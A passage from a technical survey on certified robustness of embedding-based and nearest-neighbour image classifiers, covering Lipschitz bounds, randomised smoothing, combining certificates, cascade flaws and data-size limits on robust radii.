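Suppose the four points of the small example are embeddings, the input's embedding is (0,0), and L is 2. The half-gap of 1.5 certifies an input radius of 0.75. The bisector bound of 1.819 raises this to 0.909, and the exact embedding radius of 1.864 raises it to 0.932. The attacker can change only the input, so the network's sensitivity does not affect the reference points, and their embeddings can be computed once and stored.

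Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, proved the half-gap version for image retrieval, where a program returns the stored image whose embedding is closest to the query's. Within the radius, the program may return a different image, but still one with the correct label. Khalid and Paaßen, in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, an April 2026 conference paper, proved the rule for any classifier that works on embeddings. They call their theorem "admittedly, somewhat trivial", which is fair, since nearly all the difficulty is in finding L.

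L must also match the threat norm. If L is known for l2 changes to the input, r / L is an l2 radius. Converting it to an l-infinity radius means dividing by the square root of the number of input coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the divisor is about 55, and an l2 radius of 0.75 becomes an l-infinity radius of 0.0135, or about 3.5/255.

Any preprocessing counts as part of the network. Programs often divide pixel values by their standard deviation. Dividing by 0.25 makes every distance four times larger, so it multiplies L by 4 and divides the certified radius by 4.

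### Why the result is usually conservative

Dividing an exact embedding radius by L can underestimate the exact input radius. Suppose a network halves the first coordinate of its input and doubles the second. Its Lipschitz constant is 2, so the rule certifies a radius of 0.932 in the small example. But the embedding has to move almost horizontally to reach the decision boundary, and the network shrinks horizontal changes, so the exact input radius is 3.727, four times the certified value.

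The rule assumes that the attacker can move the embedding in the most damaging direction by the full amount that the network's largest stretch allows. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) point out the same weakness in certificates for networks that label every pixel of an image, in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*. An input change of size e can move the output by up to L × e, but perhaps not that far in every direction.

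For a linear network, we can avoid much of this loss by measuring the distance to each bisector in the input space. If the network multiplies its input by a matrix M, the condition for reaching the bisector of a and b becomes

δ·(Mᵀ(b − a)) ≥ (d_b² − d_a²) / 2

where δ is now the change to the input and the distances are still between embeddings. Dividing the right-hand side by the dual norm of Mᵀ(b − a) gives the distance to the bisector. In the example, the bisector bound computed this way is 2.652, compared with 0.909 from dividing the embedding bound by L.

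### Ways to obtain L

A certificate needs an upper bound on how much the network can stretch any change. Four of the five common methods below provide one.

| Method | Does it prove a bound? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Largest stretch of a linear map | Yes | Works only for linear maps |
| Product of layer norms | Yes | Often far too large |
| Layers built to be 1-Lipschitz | Yes | Restricts the network |
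| Local bound | Yes, within a stated region | Needs extra computation for each input |
| Sampling pairs of inputs | No | Can be far too small |

For a linear map, L is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. This covers the matrix-based (Mahalanobis) distances described earlier. If a matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0, L is 10, so the Euclidean radius is a tenth of the radius in the distance the matrix defines.

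Programs often estimate the largest singular value by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a vector. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives a radius that is too large. The square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries is never smaller than the largest singular value, although it may be much larger.

**Products of layer norms.** If one layer stretches changes by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they stretch them by at most 6. ReLU and max pooling over non-overlapping windows both have Lipschitz constant 1. For an ordinary network that applies its layers in sequence, multiplying the largest stretch factors of the linear layers therefore gives a valid L.

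This product can be far too large because different layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. The product of their norms is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Ten such pairs of layers would give a product of more than a million. Finding the smallest valid L would avoid this, but Khan and colleagues note that Virmaux and Scaman proved finding it is NP-hard even for two-layer networks.

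A convolutional layer applies a small filter across the whole image, so the certificate needs a bound on the stretch of the whole layer, which can exceed the filter's length as a vector. For example, a 3-by-3 filter filled with ones has length 3 but stretches a large uniform image by a factor of almost 9.

A final step that rescales each embedding to length 1 also affects L. If every embedding has length at least m before this step, the step has Lipschitz constant 1/m. Without a minimum length, the step has no finite Lipschitz constant, because a tiny change can reverse the direction of a vector close to zero. LPIPS rescales AlexNet's features in this way at every position in the image, so a useful L for LPIPS would probably require a minimum length for those features.

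**Layers built to be 1-Lipschitz.** A designer can instead choose layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. For example, multiplying by an orthogonal matrix preserves all distances. The product of the layer norms is then 1, however many layers the network has.

Wu and colleagues consider networks with orthogonal convolutions hard to train because every layer must meet a strict constraint. The constraint need not reduce accuracy much on easy images, though. One such network in Voráček and Hein's comparison labels 98.1% of MNIST images correctly and has a certified robust accuracy of 61.0% at an l2 radius of 1.58. That certificate uses the network's own class scores, but an embedding network can have the same kind of layers.

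These certificates are also fast to compute. Massena and colleagues certify the labels of every pixel in 1024-by-1024 street images in less than 0.1 seconds. They report that their method is about 600 times faster than randomised smoothing, with comparable certificates.

**Local bounds.** A network may be much less sensitive near a particular input than elsewhere. If an analysis proves that L holds for all changes smaller than R, the certified radius is

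min(R, r / L)

A change smaller than both r / L and the radius of the region stays where L holds and moves the embedding by less than r. Suppose the embedding radius r is 3 and the network has Lipschitz constant 1 within distance 2 of the input, but 10 overall. The global constant gives a certified radius of 0.3. The local constant gives r / L = 3, but it holds only within distance 2, so the certified radius is 2. A program can try several regions and keep the largest certified radius, since each one is valid.

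The analysis has to cover the whole region, because the slope at the input does not limit the slope elsewhere. For example, a network could leave the embedding unchanged for input changes smaller than 0.1 and multiply any excess over 0.1 by 100. Its slope at the input is zero, but a change of 0.2 moves the embedding by 10. Proving a bound over a region can be slow. Massena and colleagues note that the running time of formal verification methods usually grows quadratically with the number of neurons and layers.

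The easiest way to estimate L is to change inputs at random and measure how far their embeddings move. The largest ratio of embedding movement to input change is a lower bound on L, but a certificate needs an upper bound.

The difference can be large for images. Suppose a network stretches one direction in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images by a factor of 10 and ignores all the others. A random change points almost entirely in directions the network ignores, so the average stretch is just under 0.3. Even the largest stretch among a million random changes would almost certainly be below 2. An attacker who can compute the network's gradient would find the stretched direction immediately.

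### Why a smaller L may not help

Reducing L can shrink the distance gap, so it does not always increase the certified radius. If we multiply every embedding in the small example by 0.1, L falls from 2 to 0.2 and the half-gap falls from 1.5 to 0.15, so the certified input radius is still 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75.

In the extreme case, a network that gives every input the same embedding has a Lipschitz constant L of zero, but its distance gap is also zero, so it cannot distinguish between classes. The certified radius grows only if the ratio of the gap to L increases, so reducing L helps only if the gap shrinks by a smaller proportion.

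When the reference points are embeddings of stored images, a network can improve this ratio only up to a limit. Let w be any stored image with another label. The distance between the embeddings of x and w is at most L times the distance between the images. The distance gap is no larger than the distance between these embeddings, so the half-gap certificate cannot exceed half the distance from x to w.

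For example, if the closest stored image with another label is 4 away from the input, no network can raise the half-gap certificate above 2. To reach 2, the network would have to give the input the same embedding as a stored image with the correct label, and place that embedding 4L away from the embedding of the closest image with another label. This limit applies only to the certificate, and the exact radius may be larger.

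### Training a network to stretch changes less

Khalid and Paaßen try to reduce a network's sensitivity during training. They add Gaussian noise to each training image and penalise the network if the distance between the embeddings of the original and noisy images exceeds a target multiple of the distance between the images themselves. This needs only one noisy copy of each image per training step, so it takes less computation than adversarial training, which has to search for a successful attack at each step.

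They tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, which contains photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. All their models labelled about 98% of unaltered MNIST images and about 70% of the photographs correctly. A prototype classifier trained with the penalty resisted attacks best on all three. However, they tested only the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a fairly weak attack that changes the image in a single step.

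Khan and colleagues extended this work and separated the effect of the penalty from that of the classifier. They trained each embedding network with and without the penalty, then froze it. They compared three classifiers on the resulting embeddings: a linear classifier, a support vector machine (a linear classifier trained for a large margin) and a prototype classifier with one prototype per label. The prototypes are images that pass through the same network, so a person can look at them.

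The penalty's target for L was 0.032. The table gives the prototype classifier's accuracy and the mean l2 size of the changes found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that flips the label.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images, no penalty | 97.8% | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images, with penalty | 98.1% | 76.5% | 67.2% |
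| Mean Carlini–Wagner change, no penalty | 1.57 | 0.194 | 0.387 |
| Mean Carlini–Wagner change, with penalty | 2.93 | 0.194 | 0.414 |

Khan and colleagues also attacked the MNIST models with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and is much stronger than FGSM. With l-infinity changes of up to 0.20, the penalised prototype classifier kept about 53% accuracy, while every model trained without the penalty fell to almost zero. The penalised classifier kept about 81% under FGSM with changes of the same size, so testing only with FGSM would have greatly overstated its robustness.

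The evidence for the photographs is weaker. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack found changes of the same average size with and without the penalty. On Imagenette, the difference was 0.027, which is less than one standard deviation. This difference means little, because repeating the experiment changed the mean for an unpenalised linear classifier from 0.36 to 0.46. Under PGD on Imagenette, the penalised support vector machine was more accurate than the penalised prototype classifier at the attack sizes where accuracy was still substantial.

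Khan and colleagues call all of this robustness empirical, because the penalty encourages a small L without proving one. They also measured how often the sampled training pairs broke the target:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that exceeded the target of 0.032 | 25% | 95% | 55% |
| Mean stretch | 0.028 | 0.081 | 0.041 |

The true Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the mean stretch, so on CIFAR-10 it is at least 2.5 times the target. A radius computed with L = 0.032 would therefore be at least 2.5 times what the composition rule allows.

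A heavier penalty reduced the violations but could sharply lower accuracy. Making it ten times as heavy cut the violation rate on Imagenette from 55% to 13%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 66% to 31%. On MNIST, the same increase cut the violation rate from 25% to 4% and lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

Even a violation rate of zero would prove little. On MNIST the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 784 pixels, so nearly every noisy copy is about 2.8 away from the original image. The penalty therefore almost never tests much smaller changes, and it tests only a few of the possible directions.

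The choice of target also mattered less than expected. Targets of about 0.7 or more left the penalty almost inactive, because ordinary training already kept the sampled stretches below that level. A target of zero gave nearly the same training losses as 0.032. The conference paper used a target of 1, so it is unclear how much of its reported improvement came from the penalty.

Khan and colleagues also warn about a mistake in some of their preliminary experiments, where they included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack was meant to increase. The penalty works against the changes an attacker needs, so it weakened the attack and made the classifier look much more robust than it was. For the reported results, the attack on the prototype classifier used only the classification loss.

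One could obtain a certificate by computing a proven L for the trained network, for example from the norms of its layers, and dividing the half-gap by L. The resulting radii might be small, but they would be valid however training had gone.

### Averaging embeddings over random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a bound on L for almost any network, without restricting its layers. The smoothed embedding of an input is the average embedding of all its noisy copies, which are made by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each coordinate. If the original embeddings have length at most F, Wu and colleagues prove that the smoothed embedding has an l2 Lipschitz constant of F√(2/π) / σ, or about 0.8F / σ. With F = 1 and σ = 0.5, L is about 1.6, so a distance gap of 0.6 between smoothed embeddings certifies a radius of 0.19. Wu and colleagues also derive a more precise formula, but it increases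 the radius by less than 8%, because the gap cannot exceed 2F.

A program has to estimate the smoothed embedding from a finite sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. About 3,100 copies are enough to estimate a 128-coordinate embedding to within 0.1 with probability 99.9%, according to Wu and colleagues' error bound. Each distance to a stored embedding may then be wrong by up to 0.1, so the program should subtract 0.2 from the gap. In the example, this reduces the certified radius from 0.19 to 0.125.

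Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, use the distance to a bisector instead of the half-gap. Each prototype is the average embedding of a few examples with the same label. Their printed formula has two errors that can make the radius too large:

- It divides by the squared distance between two prototypes, where the correct formula uses the distance itself. For prototypes 0.5 apart, the result is twice the correct value.
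- It considers only the two closest prototypes, but a more distant one can set the bisector bound, so a safe calculation checks them all.

*Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, 2024) applies smoothing to systems that identify people by their voices. For embeddings and prototypes of length 1, it replaces division by L with a formula that gives larger radii. If the smoothed embedding is 0.8 from the bisector, the formula gives a radius of 1.28σ, while the composition rule gives 1.00σ. The method also checks only the two closest prototypes, so it needs the same correction.

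The chance of error can add up when there are many prototypes. Korzh and colleagues estimate the distance to each of K prototypes and then the radius, allowing each estimate to fail with probability α. They give the overall error probability as 1 − (1 − α)^(K+1), which is about 67% with their default values of α = 0.001 and 1,118 speakers. This is far too high for a certificate. Dividing α by 1,119 would reduce it to about 0.1% and require only about twice as many noisy copies, because the number of copies grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

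## Combining distance-gap radii with other certificates

The half-gap, the bisector bound and the dual weights all give lower bounds on the same exact radius, so the largest of them is also a valid certificate. In the small example they are 1.5, 1.819 and 1.8636, so the input has a certified l2 radius of 1.8636.

Distance-gap radii can be combined with other certificates only when every bound concerns the same classifier, input and threat norm. Classifiers are easy to mix up. Randomised smoothing, for example, certifies the smoothed classifier, so its radius does not apply to the original network. A program may still be running the original network because it is faster.

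As with the smoothed prototypes earlier, the chances of error add up. If each of three radii has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the largest has up to a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

### Converting to one norm

Bounds in different norms need to be converted to a common norm before they are compared. The rules for l2 radii appeared earlier. Dividing an l1 radius by the square root of the number of coordinates gives an l2 radius, and dividing it by the number of coordinates gives an l-infinity radius. An l-infinity radius is also valid in l2 and l1 without any division.

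Suppose one classifier has three certificates for the same MNIST image, which has 784 coordinates:

| Certificate | As an l1 radius | As an l2 radius | As an l-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in l1 | 12 | 0.429 | 0.015 |
| 1.5 in l2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.054 |
| 0.04 in l-infinity | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Largest | 12 | 1.5 | 0.054 |

Taking the largest radius before converting would give an l2 radius of 12, eight times what the certificates support. After conversion, the l2 certificate also gives a larger l-infinity radius than the l-infinity certificate does.

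The original certificates are also worth keeping. Turning four black pixels white is a change of size 2 in l2 and 4 in l1. The l2 certificate doesn't cover this change, but the l1 certificate does.

### Using the radius of a nearby point

If a point at distance e from the input has a certified radius r larger than e, the input has the same label and a certified radius of at least r − e. In *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022) use this rule to search for points that improve the radius of a smoothed network. They report larger radii for more than 80% of images from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, with an average increase of 5%. However, the radii are estimates from random samples, and keeping the largest of many estimates favours those that are too high, so a careful user would divide the permitted error among all the points tried.

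Searching nearby points for a larger certified radius cannot improve on the half-gap. Moving the input by e changes the same-label and other-label distances by at most e each, so the half-gap changes by at most e. A nearby point's half-gap minus its distance e from the input is therefore never larger than the input's own half-gap. The same is true of the exact radius and the full bisector bound.

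The search can improve the faster bisector bound, which uses only the closest same-label point. In the earlier example on a line, with A points at −1 and 1.5 and a B point at 4, this bound gives the input at 0 a radius of 1.5. At 0.3, the closest A point is the one at 1.5, so the radius is 2.45. Subtracting the distance of 0.3 between the two inputs gives a certified radius of 2.15 for the original input.

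### The certificate of a second classifier

Suppose a system also has a neural network that scores each label. The network's certified l2 radius is the gap between its two highest scores divided by √2 × L, where L is an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this rule in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The √2 appears because two scores can move at once. An input change of size e moves the vector of scores by at most L × e. The gap narrows most when the top score falls and its rival rises by L × e / √2 each, which reduces the gap by √2 × L × e.

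In Massena and colleagues' general version, the divisor is L for l1 and 2L for l-infinity, provided that L is measured in that norm for both inputs and outputs.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that treats the last layer separately. It divides the gap between two scores by the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers times the distance between the two labels' weight vectors, and takes the smallest result over all rival labels. Suppose the earlier layers have Lipschitz constant 1, the weight vectors are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the score gap is 1.2. The last layer's largest singular value is 4.243, so the ordinary formula gives a radius of 1.2 / (√2 × 4.243) = 0.2. The weight vectors are only 2 apart, so the separate treatment gives 1.2 / 2 = 0.6. The ordinary radius is smaller because its formula also allows for changes that raise both scores equally, which cannot alter the prediction.

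If the network has L = 1 and scores the input in the small example 2.4 for A and 1.0 for B, its certified radius is 1.4 / 1.414 = 0.99. The 1-NN half-gap gives a larger radius of 1.5, but that radius is computed from the stored points and does not apply to the network. The network may well switch to B after a change of size 1.

### Answering only when both classifiers agree

One way to combine the two is to answer only when they predict the same label and abstain otherwise. If both predict A for the original input, the system has two guarantees:

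- **Its answer stays A for any change smaller than both radii.** Both classifiers still predict A, so they still agree.
- **It never gives a different label for any change smaller than the larger radius.** The classifier with that radius still predicts A. The system answers only when both agree, so A is the only label it can give.

In the example, this means:

| Size of change | 1-NN | Network | System |
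|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.99 | A | A | A |
| From 0.99 to just below 1.5 | A | Not certified | A or abstains |
| 1.5 or more | Not certified | Not certified | No guarantee |

So an attacker with a budget of 1.2 may be able to stop the system from answering but cannot make it answer B. This helps a lot if a person looks at the image after an abstention, and much less if the system has to act immediately.

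If the classifiers disagree on the original input, the system abstains, and it still abstains after any change smaller than both radii. If the size of the change is between the two radii, the system may answer, but only with the label that the classifier with the larger radius predicted for the original input, which may be wrong.

Evaluating such a system requires both classifiers' results on each test image, because their overall percentages determine its performance only to within wide ranges. For example, at an l2 radius of 1.58 on MNIST, the prototype classifier from earlier sections has 67.1% certified robust accuracy and the orthogonal network has 61.0%. Both could have a correct certificate on anywhere from 28.1% to 61.0% of images. At least one could have a correct certificate on anywhere from 67.1% to 100% of images, and on those images the system either answers correctly or abstains.

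A majority vote can also combine three classifiers. If all three predict A, the vote stays A for any change smaller than the middle radius, since at least two of them still predict A. With radii of 0.4, 0.99 and 1.5, the vote has a certified radius of 0.99.

### Why choosing the larger certificate can fail

If a combined system uses whichever classifier has the larger certificate at each input, it is unsound to report that certificate for the system, even when both certificates are exact.

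For example, put an A point at −1 and a B point at 4 on a line, so that 1-NN switches from A to B at 1.5. Let the network predict A below −1 and B above it. For an input at 0, 1-NN predicts A with radius 1.5 and the network predicts B with radius 1, so the system returns A and claims a radius of 1.5. If an attacker moves the input to 0.3, the 1-NN radius falls to 1.2 and the network's rises to 1.3, so the system switches to the network and returns B, even though neither classifier has changed its prediction.

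*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) identifies the same error in a published method, the cascade. A cascade tries several classifiers in a fixed order and returns the prediction of the first one with a certificate of the required size. If no classifier has such a certificate, it returns the last classifier's prediction without one. An attacker can therefore look for a nearby input where the earlier classifiers lose their certificates and a later one gives a different prediction.

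They built an attack on this weakness and ran it against cascades that Wong and colleagues had trained in 2018. These are the results for the larger of the two network designs tested on both MNIST and CIFAR-10:

| Images and radius | Certified robust accuracy the cascade claims | Accuracy under attack | Certified robust accuracy of the best single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.1 | 96.3% | 13.3% | 95.6% |
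| MNIST, l-infinity 0.3 | 65.5% | 9.7% | 58.0% |
| MNIST, l2 1.58 | 74.5% | 35.8% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 2/255 | 64.9% | 58.2% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 36/255 | 58.7% | 57.2% | 50.3% |

If the certificates were valid, accuracy under attack would be at least as high as the claimed accuracy, so every claim in the table is false. The cascade's accuracy under attack was below the certified accuracy of its best member in 7 of 15 comparisons, all 7 on MNIST, which doesn't support Mangal and colleagues' statement that this is almost always the case. On CIFAR-10 the cascades may be more robust than their best members, but a stronger attack could remove that advantage, and the cascade's certificate can't show whether it is real.

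### Making the combination sound

The easiest fix is to choose the classifier without looking at the input, for example by picking the one with the higher certified robust accuracy on separate validation data. An attacker who can change only the input then cannot influence the choice.

If the system must choose by certificate, it can still have a valid radius, but a smaller one. Let R be the larger certified radius at the original input and r the smaller. The system's answer has

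certified radius = (R + r) / 2 if the classifiers agree, and (R − r) / 2 if they disagree

This rule is derived here rather than taken from a published result. It requires certificates that change by no more than the distance the input moves, such as the half-gap or a network certificate based on a global Lipschitz constant L.

1. After a change of size e smaller than R, the preferred classifier keeps its label and has a radius of at least R − e.
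2. If the classifiers disagreed, the other one's radius is now at most r + e. It cannot take over while e is below (R − r) / 2.
3. If they agreed, the other classifier is harmless until it changes its label. All points within r of the original input keep the old label, so after such a change its radius is at most e − r. It cannot take over while e is below (R + r) / 2.

In the example on the line, the classifiers have radii of 1.5 and 1 and predict different labels, so the system's certified radius is 0.25, and the system does switch just past that distance. In the small example, the classifiers agree and have radii of 1.5 and 0.99, so the system's certified radius is 1.245.

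Abstaining can also repair a cascade. Suppose each classifier answers only where it has a certificate covering changes up to size ε, and the system abstains if none does. When a classifier answers at a changed input within ε of the original, its certificate there also covers the original, so it gives both inputs the same label. If all the classifiers give the original input the same label, with or without certificates, then no change up to ε can produce a different one. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) relies on this property in its analysis of cascades that abstain.

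Mangal and colleagues propose a weighted vote instead. Each classifier votes for its predicted label, and the result has a certificate for changes up to ε if

certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one rival

Certified votes cannot change. In the worst case, all uncertified votes go to the strongest rival, and the condition ensures that the winner still has more votes. Suppose five classifiers cast one vote each, with three certified votes for A, one for B and one uncertified vote. The condition holds because A keeps three votes and B can get at most two. If one of A's votes loses its certificate, the condition fails because B could get three votes and A only two.

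This vote gains little with only two classifiers. If their weights are equal, both need a certificate for the same label, and if the weights are unequal, the result always follows the classifier with the larger weight. Three classifiers can do better in principle. Mangal and colleagues describe three that are each certified and correct on half of the test inputs, with the halves overlapping so that two classifiers cover each input in 75% of the test set. The vote then has a certified robust accuracy of 75%.

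Their experiments did not achieve this. Networks trained for a cascade covered such different inputs that an equal vote certified almost nothing in one case. Networks trained independently covered nearly the same inputs, so voting added nothing, and learned weights often went almost entirely to one network. A nearest-neighbour rule might make different errors than a network does and so be a more useful third voter, but these experiments used only networks.

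### The ceiling set by the data

The distances between examples limit the radii that any combination of classifiers can achieve. If two points with different labels are D apart and a classifier is correct on both, its radii at those points add up to at most D. Otherwise, some point on the line between them would lie within both radii and have to be given both labels.

In the small example, A1 and B1 are 4.123 apart. A classifier could give A1 a radius of 3, but B1's radius would then be at most 1.123.

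Under 1-NN, each stored training point has a radius of at least half the distance to the closest training point with another label. Every radius is therefore at least half the distance between the closest pair of differently labelled training points. If a classifier labels both points in that pair correctly, at least one of them has a radius of at most half their distance. So no classifier that is correct on the whole training set has a larger minimum radius over the training points than 1-NN.

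Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, prove a related result for full data distributions. Their ideal classifier has the highest possible accuracy on inputs that can occur, and gives any other point the label of the closest such input. No equally accurate classifier can be robust over a strictly larger region around every input. They prove that k-NN approaches this ideal as the training set grows, provided k grows faster than the logarithm of the set's size but more slowly than the size itself.

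A new input's half-gap is smaller than that of a training point in the same place by half the same-label distance. In the small example, the new input at (0,0) has a half-gap of 1.5, whereas a stored A point there would have a half-gap of 2.

### How far apart real classes are

This ceiling would explain why robust classifiers perform poorly if images with different labels were often nearly identical. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest l-infinity distances between differently labelled images in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (part of ImageNet grouped into nine classes).

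| Dataset | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training images | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

They left out a few examples before computing these minima, including an SVHN image that appears twice with different labels and three such duplicates in Restricted ImageNet. No classifier can be correct on both copies of such an image.

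For the remaining images, half the smallest distance is larger than the usual attack size in every dataset. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.106, more than three times the attack size. Yang and colleagues prove that if all possible inputs with different labels are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect accuracy and a radius of r. Their classifier is 1-NN with every possible input stored, so the proof does not apply to 1-NN with a finite training set.

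They also trained networks on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 with access to the test images, and these networks kept at least 99.9% accuracy under attacks of the usual sizes. Using the test images makes this invalid as an evaluation, and accuracy under attack doesn't certify robustness, but the result suggests that ordinary networks can represent very robust classifiers for these images.

The same-label distance is the main obstacle for 1-NN. Suppose the closest training image with another label is 0.220 away from a CIFAR-10 test image. To certify a change of 0.031, the half-gap then needs a training image with the correct label less than 0.158 away, so every colour value must differ by less than 0.158. Photographs of two different cats are rarely that similar.

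### How many examples it takes

More training data reduces the same-label distance, but possibly very slowly. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, use 1-NN to prove how much data is always enough. Suppose inputs have d coordinates between 0 and 1, and some classifier is correct everywhere with an l-infinity radius of δ. Then 1-NN has an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at radius δ/2 if the number of training points is at least

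37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The proof uses the half-gap. Inputs with different labels are at least 2δ apart, so if a test input has a training point within δ, the classifier labels it correctly and the half-gap is at least (2δ − δ) / 2 = δ/2. To show that such a training point is likely, Prach and Lampert divide the space into ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes of width δ. With 37 times as many training points as boxes, a new input has on average less than a 1% chance of falling in a box with no training points.

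For δ = 0.25, this requires 592 training points in two dimensions and about 39 million in ten. For MNIST, taking δ as half the separation in the table, it would require more than 10^375 images. That is far more than necessary for digits, since Voráček and Hein certified 78.68% of test images at an l-infinity radius of 0.3 with 60,000 training images. The theorem covers inputs spread over the whole space, but images of digits occupy very little of it.

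Still, no learning method can avoid exponential growth in every case. Prach and Lampert prove this with the following family of problems:

1. Each of the first d − 1 coordinates is −1 or 1 at random.
2. An unknown rule assigns a label, −1 or 1, to each combination of these coordinates.
3. The last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

Reading the sign of the last coordinate gives perfect accuracy, but an attacker can erase that sign with a change of size δ. A robust classifier has to use the other coordinates. Rounding them back to −1 or 1 and applying the rule tolerates any change smaller than 1, so a robust classifier exists. But when every rule is equally likely, the training examples give no information about combinations they do not contain, so a learner can only guess on those combinations.

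With n training examples and ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 coordinates, the examples cover at most 1 in 64 of the combinations. Any learning method, including any way of combining classifiers, then has average robust accuracy below 51%. For a million examples, 27 coordinates are enough for this bound to hold.

Real images are surely less extreme, but CIFAR-10 has a somewhat similar structure. Prach and Lampert kept the 16 directions in which the images vary most and the 2,560 in which they vary least, and removed the 496 in between. An ordinary network trained on the resulting images still labelled 86% of test images correctly, compared with 94% on complete images. For a network built to be 1-Lipschitz, certified robust accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255 fell from 62% to 35%. Much of the information that helps ordinary accuracy therefore seems to lie in variations too small for a robust classifier to use.

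They also estimated that on CIFAR-10 the distance to the nearest training image falls roughly as n^(−1/28), where n is the number of training images. Halving the distance would therefore take about 270 million times as many images, and bringing it close to 1 in l2 would take at least 10^31 images. That last figure is unreliable because it extrapolates across 26 orders of magnitude, but collecting more images is clearly not a practical way to make pixel-based 1-NN robust.

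Networks gain more from extra data. In the same experiments, doubling the training set raised certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5 percentage points. The best 1-Lipschitz network that Prach and Lampert cite reached 78.1% at 36/255 after training with a million extra generated images, compared with 41.5% for the prototype classifier whose exact radii were given earlier.

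## Choosing reference points and distances that give larger radii

More training data can make nearest-neighbour radii smaller where labels are noisy. Extra examples bring same-label points closer to an input, which helps, but they also bring points with other labels closer, and under 1-NN one such point is enough to change the prediction. Larger radii then require a vote among many neighbours, a better choice of reference points, or a different distance.

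### How label noise removes robustness

Suppose there are two labels and each training label has a 10% chance of being wrong. For any fixed k, the exact radius then shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove this by looking for a place near the input where all the neighbours happen to have the wrong label:

1. Choose many small, separate balls, all within distance e of the input.
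2. With enough training examples, each ball contains at least k of them. The k nearest neighbours of one ball's centre are then different points from those of another's, and their labels are independent.
3. For k = 3, the chance that all three neighbours of a given centre have the wrong label is 0.1³, or one in a thousand.
4. With 5,000 balls, the chance that this happens at least once is over 99%. The prediction differs there, so the exact radius is at most e.

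Test accuracy does not show this. In the example, a test label agrees with its neighbour's label if both are right or both are wrong, so the accuracy of 1-NN stays at 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% while the radii go to zero.

A vote can overcome the noise if k grows with the training set. The Bayes optimal classifier knows the true probabilities and gives every input its more likely label. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that k-NN's robust regions approach those of this classifier if k is at least of order √(d n log n), for n training examples with d coordinates. For MNIST this is about 22,700 neighbours, ignoring constant factors, but the training set has only about 6,000 images of each digit. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri consider such values too high to use in practice.

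They left open whether k has to be so large. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's result in the previous section requires only that k grow faster than log n, although it uses a related definition of robustness, in which the required region depends on how far away the other class is. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also prove that growth no faster than log n is not always enough. Their counterexample spreads inputs evenly between 0 and 1 and gives input x the label 1 with probability x. Just above 0.5, label 1 is only slightly more likely, so if k grows no faster than log n, some group of k neighbours there will probably have the wrong majority. The result concerns rates of growth and doesn't give a safe k for a particular training set, so a k just above 11, the logarithm of 60,000, may not be enough for 60,000 training points.

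### Pruning points with doubtful labels

The alternative that Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri propose is to clean the training set and then use ordinary 1-NN. Their algorithm handles two labels, 0 and 1:

1. For each training point, average the labels of its m nearest training points, where m = 3 log(2n/δ) / Δ².
2. If the average differs from 1/2 by more than Δ, give the point the majority label as its confident label.
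3. Mark the point for keeping if its own label matches its confident label, and every training point within distance r has the same confident label.
4. Keep all the marked points, and as many others as possible without keeping two differently labelled points within r of each other.
5. Run 1-NN on the points that remain.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri set Δ to 0.45 and δ to 0.1 in their experiments. With 2,000 training points, these values make m 157, and a point gets a confident label only if more than 95% of its m nearest neighbours agree. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri warn that the largest separated set is unstable even when the training set is large, although skipping the first three steps and keeping that set would be easier.

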